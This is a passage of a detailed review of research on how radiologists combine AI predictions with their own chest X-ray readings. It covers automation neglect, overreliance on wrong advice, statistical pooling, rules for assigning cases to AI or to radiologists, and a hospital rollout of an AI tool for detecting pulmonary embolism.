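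Regression to the mean may explain part of the gap, because readings that were far too high by chance are likely to fall in the group where the AI should help. It is a weaker explanation for the group where AI assistance should do harm. The ideal reasoner improved a lot in that group, which suggests that most of the unaided readings there were also too high. A second reading should then have been lower and better, but the radiologists' readings got worse.

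The ideal improvement of 0.077 is about a third of the typical unaided deviation, but it probably overstates how much the AI could help. The ideal reasoner uses the AI prediction correctly and also corrects the radiologist's own probabilities, which tended to be too high. When the researchers recalibrated the image-only readings without using the AI, the average deviation fell from 0.226 to 0.187, a drop about half the size of the ideal improvement. The comparison is rough, because it covers all three designs and the recalibration was fitted to the same answers that it corrected, but a good part of the potential gain seems to come from calibrating the radiologists' own probabilities better.

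### Other explanations

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists lowered their probabilities on average and became more accurate. Fear of being sued for a missed diagnosis might lead radiologists to let the AI raise their probabilities but never lower them, most simply by reporting whichever is higher, their own probability or the AI's. That would explain why uncertain predictions pushed them upwards, but not why they lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident. In the invented case, if the AI had given 5% instead of 40%, a radiologist who reported the higher number would have stayed at 20%, while the estimated weights give 18%.

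The researchers did not pre-register the model or the tests they used to choose between its versions, so they could have settled on an explanation after seeing what fitted. Their pre-registered plan partly guards against this, because it included all the findings with AI predictions, and the version that ignores the overlap also fits best there. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports that it beat 11 other models of updating in the first version of the researchers' paper. ("DGP" means "data-generating process", here the process that produces the AI's advice.) The model could still fit better than those 11 without correctly describing what radiologists think.

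The weights also don't show whether radiologists combine evidence badly or combine it well but start from mistaken beliefs. A radiologist who underestimates the AI's accuracy will give it little weight, which is reasonable given that belief. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on which explanation is right. Few of their participants called the AI inaccurate in the survey, but they may not have known how often its mistakes coincided with their own, since the training gave them no information about that.

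Reported probabilities alone may not be enough to answer the question. Kovach and colleagues point out that if people can hold any belief about how the AI's advice depends on what they have seen, Bayes' rule can account for any change of mind except one from complete certainty. The model makes testable predictions only because it assumes that people ignore the overlap.

Yu and colleagues, who include four of the original experimenters, are similarly cautious. They warn against using the effects of the AI's error to infer how radiologists think, because in these data the error is related to both the correct answer and the radiologist's own probability estimate.

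### Recalibrated readings

As a check, the researchers recalibrated each radiologist's unaided probabilities and re-estimated the weights. This produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with automation neglect.

| | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities as reported | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.60 | 0.64 | 93.2 |

On these numbers, radiologists underweight both sources and give their own reading only slightly more weight than the AI prediction. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as robust to recalibration. This is hardly true of automation neglect, but it is true of signal dependence neglect, since the versions that allow for overlap still fit far worse, with J-statistics of 420 and 551.

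One reason not to prefer the recalibrated weights is that the model fits much worse with them. Another is that the lower d may be partly an artefact. Suppose a radiologist reading without the AI says 20% when the finding is present only 10% of the time. Recalibration changes the log-odds of that unaided reading from −1.39 to −2.20. If the AI adds nothing and the radiologist says 20% again, the model can match that answer only if d is 0.63, even though the radiologist hasn't changed their reading. A value of 0.64 could therefore mostly reflect radiologists overstating their probabilities.

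The weights on the original scale measure how far radiologists moved from their first answer, and by that measure they moved less than the AI's evidence warranted. It is much less certain that they undervalued the AI relative to the actual value of their own reading.

### When radiologists follow wrong advice

Other experiments have found that doctors rely on AI too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 40 mammograms were, with an AI suggestion for each. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

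These results are compatible with radiologists giving the AI low weight. People often use "automation bias" for any case in which someone makes a mistake by following a machine, and this can happen to a radiologist who gives the AI less weight than their own reading. With the estimated weights and a base rate of 15%, a radiologist who starts at a probability of 5% would move to 17% if the AI gave 90%. That move is far too small if the AI's probabilities are reliable, but it is still in the wrong direction if the patient is healthy.

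Yu and colleagues measured how seeing AI predictions affected radiologists' readings across 15 findings. When the AI was within 20 percentage points of the experts' average, seeing its prediction brought radiologists 0.7 points closer to that average. When the AI was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, seeing its prediction moved them 17 points further away.

The direction of the AI's error mattered too. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high increased radiologists' error by 2.9 points, but predictions that were too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7 points. This is probably because the radiologists' own probabilities were too high, so lowering them helped even when the AI was wrong.

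The weight people give an AI probably also depends on the task and the form of the advice. The mammogram readers saw a suggested category and had to choose one themselves, so they could easily accept the suggestion outright. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance in pathology, participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Those weights apply to percentages, not log-odds, so they can't be compared directly with 0.26 and 0.88.

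### Which radiologists gain

The estimates of b and d describe a typical radiologist, but individual weights varied. We can conclude little just from the fact that 48% of radiologists did better with AI assistance, because about half would appear to improve by chance if the AI made no difference to anyone.

Yu and colleagues found that radiologists differed in how much they gained from AI, even after adjusting for chance. When the radiologists were split into two halves by how much they gained, error with AI fell by 0.47 percentage points in the half that gained more and rose by 0.36 points in the other. These changes are small compared with the differences in skill between radiologists, whose error without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it.

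Radiologists' experience, specialty and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would gain more from the AI. Those expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the rest improved by 0.09. The researchers suggest that a hospital may have to test each radiologist with the AI on a realistic set of cases before deciding whether to provide it.

Martin considered accuracy together with the gap between confidence and accuracy, and these better predicted how much a radiologist gained from the AI. Among radiologists with the same gap, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more. Among those with the same accuracy, a gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with a gain 0.49 points larger. Both differences are about as large as the average gain of 0.52 points.

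This is consistent with Yu and colleagues, who found no reliable link with skill when they tested skill on its own. When Martin tested accuracy on its own, the link was only half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Accurate radiologists presumably also tended to have smaller gaps, and because high accuracy and a small gap have opposite effects, testing either one alone understates its effect.

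The updating model suggests why overconfidence might make AI assistance less useful. A radiologist who says 2% when 10% would be justified starts much further from the one-third cut-off on the log-odds scale. The AI prediction would have to raise their log-odds by about 3.2 to change their recommendation, compared with 1.5 for a well-calibrated colleague. But Martin's results are correlations, so they don't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would make AI assistance more useful. Radiologists in hospitals also normally have some clinical history, and the link with calibration was weaker with the history (0.26 points) than without it (0.64), though neither figure was statistically significant by itself.

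### Advice without a probability

Many AI tools give a flag or recommendation without a probability. Kovach and colleagues studied how people respond to such advice in an online experiment with 377 US residents. Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI prediction that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could revise their estimate.

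As with the radiologists, the AI was more accurate than nearly all of the participants, who made limited use of its advice. The AI was right 76% of the time, while the participants were right 62% of the time before seeing its advice and 66% afterwards, so they would have done much better by copying it. They left their answer unchanged in 79% of rounds.

Fitting the log-odds model to these answers gives weights of 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the participant's own judgement, which again shows automation neglect. But the model describes the changes in participants' answers poorly. It predicts the largest changes for people who are unsure, whereas participants changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a confident answer and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

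Kovach and colleagues found that an "inertial" rule fits better. Under this rule, people who already agree with the advice keep their probability estimate, and everyone else moves theirs part of the way to 50%, the nearest probability that agrees with the advice. The researchers estimate that participants moved 56% of the way. The table uses the published estimates to compare the two rules when the AI predicted that the face was more likely over 21.

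| Probability before the advice | Log-odds model | Inertial rule | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10% | 29% | 32% |
| 45% | 62% | 48% | about 53% |

Across all the answers, the log-odds model captured 42% of the predictable variation, and the inertial rule captured 91%. But in a comparison of three rules fitted to each participant separately, the log-odds model fit 38% of participants best, more than either of the other rules.

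The experiment also tested whether telling participants more about the AI's accuracy would help them use it. Half of them learned how accurate it was overall, and how often it was right about people over and under 21. They revised their answers in much the same way as the other half. Both groups already had a fairly good idea of the AI's accuracy, estimating it at 67% to 68% on average, so there was little to correct. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave it more weight, and those who were more confident in their own answers gave it less. This is some evidence against the idea that radiologists would use an AI well if they were told how accurate it was, although judging ages from photographs is very different from reading X-rays, and the participants had no training.

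Kovach and colleagues also looked for the same patterns in the radiologists' data. When the AI was fairly confident, radiologists seemed to change their assessments most if its prediction contradicted an extreme reading they had made. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the photographs. The participants shown photographs revised an answer they had given seconds earlier, but the radiologists read the X-ray again, often weeks later, so an extreme first reading would tend to be followed by a more moderate one even without an AI.

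Under the inertial rule, people who receive advice as a probability move a fixed fraction of the way from their own number to the AI's. A radiologist who did this would also raise a reading of 20% when the AI gave 40%, without any view on whether the two were independent. This kind of averaging always gives an answer between the two numbers, but the right answer in the invented case was 17%, below both.

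## Who should combine the sources: the radiologist, a formula or an assignment rule

A hospital that has an AI prediction for every chest X-ray could show it to the radiologist, hide it and combine it with the radiologist's probability afterwards, or let the AI handle some patients without a radiologist. The last two options are worth considering because radiologists in the main experiment did no better on average when they saw the AI's predictions, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them.

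### What each side argues

Supporters of AI assistance want the radiologist to see the prediction and make the decision. As Agarwal and colleagues describe the argument, a radiologist can correct the AI's mistakes and often knows things about the patient that the AI does not. Regulation also favours this arrangement, because most of the clinical tools the FDA has approved support a doctor instead of acting alone. Keeping a doctor in charge also provides accountability, but only if the doctor really decides. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues warn in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) that people who accept an AI's answer without checking it give up their responsibility while appearing to be in control.

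Supporters of statistical pooling want the radiologist to read the image without seeing the AI prediction. A formula fitted to past cases would then combine the radiologist's probability with the AI's. The formula uses the same weights every time and can allow for overlap between the two sources. Irwig and colleagues made a similar case for combining the clinical history with a reading made without it. Solomon and colleagues write that simply merging doctors' and AI systems' decisions has increased accuracy in dermatology.

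Agarwal and colleagues prefer an assignment rule, under which AI would decide some cases and radiologists would decide others, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. They conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". This recommendation depends on radiologists continuing to combine the evidence badly. The researchers think AI may replace radiologists on particular cases and still complement them in the job as a whole. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

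### How the formula works

To measure how much pooling could achieve, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression:

log-odds of the finding = a + r × (radiologist's probability) + s × (AI prediction)

The regression finds the values of a, r and s that best fit the expert panel's answers. The radiologists gave their probabilities after reading the images with the clinical history but without the AI, so the formula also uses whatever they learned from the history.

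In the earlier invented case, the radiologist's probability is 20%, the AI's is 40% and the right answer is 17%. If a regression on past cases gives a = −3.8, r = 3 and s = 4, the log-odds are −3.8 + 0.6 + 1.6 = −1.6, which is a probability of 17%. The formula can give an answer below both numbers because s measures only what the AI adds once the radiologist's probability is known, and the constant a lowers every answer to allow for how rare the finding is and how often radiologists overstate its probability.

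On the two main findings, the AI alone had an AUC of 0.85 and the pooled probabilities had an AUC of 0.88. With pooling, the chance of ranking a patient with the finding below one without it falls from 15% to 12%. AUC depends only on ranking, so this gain must come from information in the radiologists' readings and not from correcting their overstatement.

The pooled probabilities outperformed 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone outperformed 78%. About one radiologist in seven still did better than the pool. The formula gives every radiologist's reading the same weight, so it probably undervalues the best readers. A hospital could fit separate weights for each radiologist, but it would need many of each radiologist's past readings, from cases where the correct diagnosis is reliably known.

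### Limits of the pooling result

The researchers calculated the AUC of 0.88 on the same readings they used to choose the formula's three numbers. A formula this simple probably doesn't overfit much. But all 324 patients came from one university's hospitals, so another hospital might need different weights.

The gain is also smaller for individual findings. The table shows the share of radiologists that the AI and the pool each outperformed.

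| Finding | AI alone | AI pooled with a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 69% | 73% |
| Airspace opacity | 69% | 71% |
| Pneumonia | 58% | 62% |
| Oedema | 42% | 47% |
| Atelectasis | 89% | 89% |
| Pneumothorax | 43% | 43% |
| Fluid around the lung | 54% | 54% |

Pooling added two percentage points on one of the two main findings and four on the other, but eight when the researchers analysed them together. Some of the larger gain may come from ranking opacity cases against cardiomediastinal ones. If the AI's probabilities are higher for one finding than for the other, a radiologist's reading can correct the mismatch, but that doesn't help a doctor judge whether a particular patient has an opacity. Most radiologists outperformed the pool on oedema and pneumothorax.

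The benefit of adding a radiologist's reading also depends on the diagnostic standard. In the clear cases, where the correct answer was most certain, the pool outperformed 62% of radiologists and the AI alone 61%, so the reading added almost nothing. When the other participants set the standard from readings made with the clinical history, the pool outperformed 63% and the AI alone only 43%. This larger gain isn't surprising, since a radiologist's reading helps to predict what other radiologists on the same panel will say.

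Pooling might also change what radiologists report. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 60% likely and the AI predicts 10%. With the invented weights above, the formula gives 17%, well below the typical follow-up cut-off of about one-third. A radiologist who is sure the patient needs a CT scan could get one by reporting 91% instead of 60%. If many radiologists did this, the weights would no longer suit their reports, and refitting the formula to give radiologists less weight would encourage them to exaggerate more. Agarwal and colleagues recognise that radiologists might respond strategically, but leave the problem to future work. In calculating their AUC of 0.88, they assume that radiologists would keep reporting as they did when no formula would use their answers.

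### Errors and reading time

Pooling improves the use of a reading that the hospital has already paid for. An assignment rule also considers whether the reading is worth paying for. The rule that Agarwal and colleagues propose looks at the AI prediction for one finding and then chooses the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with AI assistance. It picks the option with the lowest total cost:

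total cost = m × (expected errors) + cost of reading

Here m is the cost in dollars of missing a finding. The rule counts a false alarm as half a missed finding, because the typical participant treated it that way. A radiologist's reading costs $10, roughly what the researchers paid, and the AI prediction is free. AI assistance doesn't reduce the cost of a reading, because radiologists took slightly longer when they saw the prediction.

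If a radiologist's reading costs $10 and a missed finding costs $100, the radiologist has to prevent the equivalent of ten missed findings per 100 patients to cover the cost of the readings. This is almost impossible for opacities, since radiologists working alone make errors equivalent to about 12.4 missed findings per 100 patients. If a missed finding costs $10,000, the radiologist has to prevent the equivalent of only one per 1,000 patients.

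For opacities, the assignment rule leaves nearly all cases to the AI when a missed finding costs less than $100. As the cost rises, the rule sends more cases to radiologists, but their share levels off at 51%, and they read most of these cases without AI assistance. A missed pneumonia or tumour presumably costs far more than $100, so the high-cost results are more relevant to a hospital.

When errors are this expensive, the rule gives the AI the remaining 49% of cases because the AI makes fewer errors on them than a radiologist would, and no longer to save money. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, the hospital saves about $4.90 per patient and makes fewer errors. The researchers got similar results when they charged $3.60 per minute of the radiologist's time instead of a flat fee.

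### Why so few cases go to an assisted radiologist

The assignment rule gives few cases to radiologists assisted by AI. When the AI gives a finding less than a 20% chance, its predictions make radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate still, so there is little reason to pay for an assisted reading. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes them less accurate, so the rule assigns them the case without showing them the prediction.

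The work would be divided very differently with an ideal reasoner. As before, the AI would decide nearly every case when a missed finding costs less than $100. Above that, the share of cases going to the ideal reasoner with AI assistance would rise sharply. At $10,000, the AI alone would still decide 21% of cases, because the ideal reasoner would reach the same decision and the $10 would be wasted. The ideal reasoner would have no reason to read without the AI prediction, since it is free.

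The argument for separating radiologists from AI therefore depends on the mistakes radiologists make when they combine the evidence. If they stopped making these mistakes, then by the same calculation it would be better to give them AI assistance in most cases where missing a finding has serious consequences.

A hospital might be able to get some of the ideal reasoner's advantage without changing how radiologists think. A radiologist could read the uncertain cases without seeing the AI prediction, and a formula could then pool the two probabilities. This would cost the same $10. But pooling isn't one of the three options in the assignment rule, so we can't infer from the 51% figure how many cases would be worth sending to a radiologist under this arrangement.

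### Problems with dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues apply their rule to one finding at a time, and say this suits situations where the treating doctor knows which finding matters. For most chest X-rays, the doctor doesn't know this. If the AI rules out an opacity but the radiologist still has to check the heart, the hospital saves little reading time. If the rule gave the AI 49% of cases for each of five findings, and the findings were independent, the AI would decide all five for only about 3% of patients. Findings tend to be absent together, so the real share would be higher, but probably still much lower than 49%.

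The rule also depends on radiologists reading the assigned cases as they read the mixed set in the experiment. Suppose 147 of 1,000 patients have the finding, and the AI decides 490 cases, 2% of which have it. About 27% of the 510 patients left for the radiologist then have the finding, up from 14.7% of the original group. A radiologist who doesn't know how the hospital chose the cases will expect too little disease, while one who does know learns something about the hidden AI prediction. The researchers note that collaborative systems may change what people expect of the cases they receive, and refer to later work by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025).

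The AI's share of cases also depends on the diagnostic standard. It gets 49% of the opacity cases because its decisions agree with the Mount Sinai experts. Measured against the other participants' answers, it outperformed fewer than half of the radiologists on accuracy, so a rule fitted to those answers would probably give it fewer cases. Too few patients had predictions above 80% to measure precisely whether the AI or the radiologists do better on them, and a hospital might hesitate to let the AI act alone when it predicts a high probability that something is wrong.

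### Choosing when to give advice

An assignment rule can show the AI's predictions for some cases and hide them for others. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) propose that an AI should advise an expert only when the expected benefit justifies interrupting them. In their setup, the expert decides first, so advice can change the decision only if it contradicts the expert, who then has to spend time resolving the disagreement.

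For a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally bad, the benefit of contradicting the expert is:

chance the expert accepts the advice × (chance the AI is right − chance the expert is right)

Suppose that when the AI and the expert disagree, the AI is right 70% of the time and the expert 30%. If the expert accepts the AI's advice 30% of the time, giving it prevents an average of 0.12 errors per disagreement. If resolving a disagreement counts as a tenth of an error, the advice is barely worthwhile. If the expert accepts the advice only 20% of the time, the benefit falls to 0.08 and the AI should not give it.

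Wolczynski and colleagues used simulated experts to test withholding some of an AI's advice, with data on heart disease, loans and staff turnover. In one heart disease simulation, the expert was right 83% of the time and an ordinary AI 78%. Always giving the ordinary AI's advice led to a worse outcome than leaving the expert alone, even when resolving disagreements carried no penalty. An AI that withheld some advice improved the outcome when the penalty was small and avoided most of the harm when it was large. This supports withholding some advice, but the method needs a good estimate of when each expert will accept advice, and no radiologists took part.

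### Designing the whole arrangement

What to show the radiologist is a separate choice from which cases to assign. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) combine the two in a "mechanism" with three rules: when to ask a person, what to show that person, and how to pool the person's answer with the AI's. They call people impressionable because people's answers depend on how the AI's advice is presented. They cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people could perform better when they were told that the AI had passed them a case but weren't shown its prediction.

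The method trains a model to predict the outcome of each option for each case. A hospital can then enter its own cost for a radiologist's time and get a new assignment without retraining the model. Gao and colleagues tested the method on the readings of the 159 radiologists in the no-repeats design of the main experiment. They trained the model on 259 patients and tested it on the other 65. The method had the same three options as the original rule, but it used the X-ray as well as the AI prediction.

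The score is one minus the deviation from the diagnostic standard, so higher is better. A penalty of 0.02 means involving a radiologist is as bad as moving a probability two percentage points away from the standard. The table compares the method with the best single option, which the researchers chose using data from the training patients and applied to every test case.

| Cost of a radiologist | Opacity cases sent to a radiologist | Gain on opacity | Cardiomediastinal cases sent to a radiologist | Gain on cardiomediastinal |
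|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 0.024 | 78% | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 54% | 0.012 | 2% | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0.019 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The new method's gains are modest, and some appear only because it was compared with an option that was not the best one in the test. When using a radiologist carried no penalty, that option was to give every case to an assisted radiologist, which had worked best on the training patients. On cardiomediastinal abnormality, it scored 0.743 in the test and the new method scored 0.768, but using the AI for every patient also scored 0.768. Only the opacity result shows a benefit from assigning cases individually, with 0.795 for the new method, 0.771 for assisted radiologists and 0.697 for the AI. Even that difference is uncertain, because the test included only 65 X-rays.

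The score also has the same weakness as the original experiment's main measure, because answering zero for every patient would score about 0.85, better than any of these arrangements.

The share of cases assigned to radiologists seems to depend heavily on how errors are counted. Agarwal and colleagues scored follow-up decisions and sent at most 51% of opacity cases to radiologists. Gao and colleagues scored probabilities and sent 94% of opacity cases to radiologists when their time was assigned no cost. The two rules also used different information, so the scoring may not explain the whole gap. Still, a hospital should be wary of adopting either percentage as a target.

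Changing how the AI's advice is displayed has so far helped only a little. Gao and colleagues also simulated people doing two simpler tasks, one on art and one on sarcasm, using a model of behaviour fitted to real interactions with an AI. The best adjustment to the AI's displayed confidence raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.6% on the art task and from 72.2% to 73.3% on the sarcasm task. Using the AI's answers directly would have given 77.7% on art and 77.6% on sarcasm.

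### Practice and order

Another response is to help radiologists combine the evidence better themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that training could be valuable because the ideal reasoner gains so much from AI assistance. The brief training they gave their participants was evidently not enough.

The part of the experiment with repeats after a gap gives some evidence on whether practice helps. Each radiologist in this part made 120 readings with AI assistance over four sessions. If they had learned to use the AI better, its effect should have improved from session to session. Relative to the no-repeats design, the effect of AI assistance on the deviation was 0.007 higher in the first session, 0.004 lower in the second, 0.003 higher in the third and 0.005 higher in the fourth. The standard errors are about 0.01, so none of these differences is distinguishable from zero, and there is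 no sign of a trend.

Proper training might still help. Radiologists can't easily learn when to overrule an AI unless they find out which of them was right, and the researchers leave the effects of feedback and longer experience to future studies. In the photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues, telling people how accurate the AI was made little difference, which suggests that feedback on individual cases is more worth trying than overall accuracy figures.

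The order of presentation, which Fogliato and colleagues studied in *Who Goes First?*, might also matter. Radiologists who must commit to a probability before seeing the AI prediction may be less likely to adopt it without thinking, but also less willing to follow it when it is right.

The main experiment gives a rough test of whether the order matters, by comparing radiologists who saw the AI prediction second with those in the no-repeats design. The effect of AI assistance on the deviation from the standard differed by no more than 0.001 between the two groups, with a standard error of 0.008. Radiologists who had already committed to an answer also moved about as far towards the AI as the others. However, the groups contained different radiologists, and those who saw the prediction second also got a second look at the X-ray. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit or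 harm from the order.

### Showing similar cases

Solomon and colleagues tried giving doctors a way to check the AI's diagnosis. Their method, two-factor retrieval, shows the diagnosis next to four X-rays that other physicians have confirmed as examples of it. If the AI's diagnosis is pneumothorax, the doctor can compare the patient's X-ray with four confirmed cases. This is meant to make a wrong diagnosis easier to spot when the examples don't match the patient's X-ray.

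They tested it online with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from 14 options. Three X-rays came without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional map of the areas that most influenced it, and three with the diagnosis and the four examples. They chose the images so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them. The last column below combines the two accuracy figures in that proportion.

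| What the physician saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and highlighted areas | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Showing the AI's diagnosis produced most of the improvement. Adding examples raised the figure by about five percentage points when the AI was right, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (57% to 81% with examples, 51% to 76% without), so the difference could be due to chance. Among the radiologists, the figures when the AI was right were 65% with examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the highlighted areas, each based on only about 50 readings.

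The researchers also report that the examples helped most when physicians were unsure of their answer. Accuracy in these cases was about 30% with the examples, 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 10% with the highlighted areas. However, the physicians rated their confidence after seeing the AI's output, so the examples may have changed which answers counted as low-confidence. If the result holds up, it would be useful, since unsure doctors have the most to gain from a second opinion.

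The first and last rows of the table suggest that physicians had the same difficulty as the radiologists in the main experiment. Physicians without AI were right much less often on the images that the AI got wrong, so physicians and the AI tended to fail on the same cases. Copying the AI every time would have given 67% accuracy, better than any group in the table. A physician who followed the AI whenever it was right and ignored it whenever it was wrong would have reached about 75%. Reaching 75% this way requires recognising the AI's mistakes, and physicians were no better at this with the four examples on the screen than with the diagnosis alone.

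## Whether the findings hold in hospitals and with AI that reads the history

The radiologists in the main experiment read past patients' X-rays, recorded their answers with sliders and had no time limit. In a hospital, radiologists write reports in prose while other patients wait, and a missed diagnosis can harm a patient and lead to a lawsuit. They may also work with the same AI tool for years. Stanford released its image-only network in 2019, and some newer systems also read the clinical history.

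### How hospital work differs

Radiologists rarely state probabilities in their written reports. "Possible pneumonia" might mean 30% to one radiologist and 60% to another, so nobody could estimate the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 from ordinary reports. Researchers who study hospitals usually reduce each report to a yes or a no, so they miss any change in the radiologist's confidence that doesn't change the conclusion.

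Radiologists in hospitals can also look at a patient's earlier images, but no patient in the main experiment had any. Thormahlen, Wessels and Viljoen (2024), in *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, found that 23 of 24 radiologists at a large Johannesburg hospital always compare a new image with an old one if they can. A shadow that looked the same two years ago is probably a scar. An AI given only today's image can't make this comparison, so the experiment may understate what radiologists contribute.

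Fear of blame could make radiologists in hospitals follow the AI more than they did in the experiment, because rejecting a warning that turns out to be right leaves a record of that decision. Time pressure could make them rely on the AI more or less, since a busy radiologist might accept its answer without checking it or not look at it at all.

The difference in experience with the AI may matter most. Each radiologist in the main experiment made at most 120 readings with AI assistance and got no feedback. A hospital radiologist may see hundreds of the AI's warnings and sometimes learns what happened to the patient.

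### A hospital rollout

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows radiologists at a large academic health system as it introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Eight sites adopted the tool between August 2019 and July 2022. The data cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists, and a little under half of the scans predate the tool.

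The tool gives a yes or a no, without a probability. If it finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. The alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so the tool served more as a second opinion than as a way to sort the queue.

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The researchers take this to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But the two rates would differ even if radiologists never looked at the AI's answer, because most scans show no clot. Suppose 10% of patients have a clot, and the radiologist and the AI each catch 90% of clots and correctly clear 98% of the other patients. If their errors are independent, the radiologist will agree with 75% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. In the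 real data, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, with only the AI reporting a clot in 1.7% of scans and only the radiologist reporting one in 1.6%.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year but only 12% by year two, after which the rate levelled off. They overrode 2% to 3% of its negative results throughout. Some of the fall in rejections may not reflect radiologists changing their habits, because sites joined at different times, staff came and went, and the developer improved how the tool fitted into the reading software.

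Radiologists also continued to differ in how often they rejected positive results. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% to rejecting none, while the most sceptical 5% still rejected about half or more in the fifth year. Women rejected 12% on average and men 18%. Neither years of experience nor working at night or at weekends made a clear difference.

The researchers also measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's picture of the suspected clot. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's positive results, compared with 81% for those who rarely did it and for those who did it for nearly half. The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked at the pictures ignored the alerts, while those who looked most often examined them closely enough to find reasons to reject them.

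### More agreement, but not necessarily more accuracy

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give three possible reasons why rejections fell: radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, stopped checking it, or wanted to avoid blame for missing a clot the AI had found. An invented example shows how much the reason matters. Suppose the AI reports 100 clots, of which 85 are real.

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms accepted | Total errors |
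|---|---|---|---|
| First year: 30 rejected | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| Later, if radiologists learned: 12 rejected | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Later, if they stopped checking: 12 rejected | 10 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists reject only false alarms in the second row, and reject results more or less at random in the third. The rejection rate is 12% in both rows, so we can't use it to tell which of these happened.

High agreement with the AI's negative results could be a bad sign too, because a radiologist who always accepts them will miss every clot that the AI misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers.

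The hospital's other records are inconclusive. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the tool arrived and 10.3% afterwards. The tool may have changed few diagnoses, or it may have helped radiologists find more clots and dismiss a similar number of false alarms.

The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but in their data, deaths within 30 days of the first scan rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, an increase of more than five standard errors. This is weak evidence that the AI did harm, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and emergency departments' share of the scans rose from 56% to 75%. For the same reasons, stable mortality would have been weak evidence that the AI was safe.

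### What the follow-up scans showed

When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, a second scan might show which was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days.

When only the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the second scans, both found one on 15%, and only the radiologist found one on the remaining 31%. When only the AI had reported a clot on the first scan, both found no clot on 65% of the second scans and both found one on 31%.

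Clots can dissolve during treatment, so a clear second scan doesn't show that the first diagnosis was wrong. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both reported a clot on the first scan, they both found one again on only 36% of the second scans. A clot on the second scan may also be new, so it doesn't confirm the first diagnosis. The second scans therefore don't show that radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where they overrode a negative AI result.

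The groups are also very small. The percentages fit 48 patients in whom only the radiologist had reported a clot and 26 in whom only the AI had. Doctors chose whom to scan again, so these patients were presumably unusual.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the tool's effect on accuracy using its staggered rollout and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. Until they do, the study neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that AI assistance brings no average benefit. It shows that radiologists' use of an AI can change a lot in two years, and the main experiment was too short to detect such a change.

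### The history that radiologists receive

Clinical history helped slightly in the main experiment, where the average patient had about 34 laboratory results. Hospital request forms often contain much less. Lacson and colleagues judged that missing or inaccurate information in the request could have affected the interpretation of 43% of the scans they examined. Their reviewers largely agreed about which requests were faulty. Castillo and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on whether a request contradicted the patient's notes and 0.72 on whether it was incomplete, where 1 is perfect. The share of diagnoses that would have changed is probably lower than 43%, because that figure includes every scan whose interpretation could have been affected.

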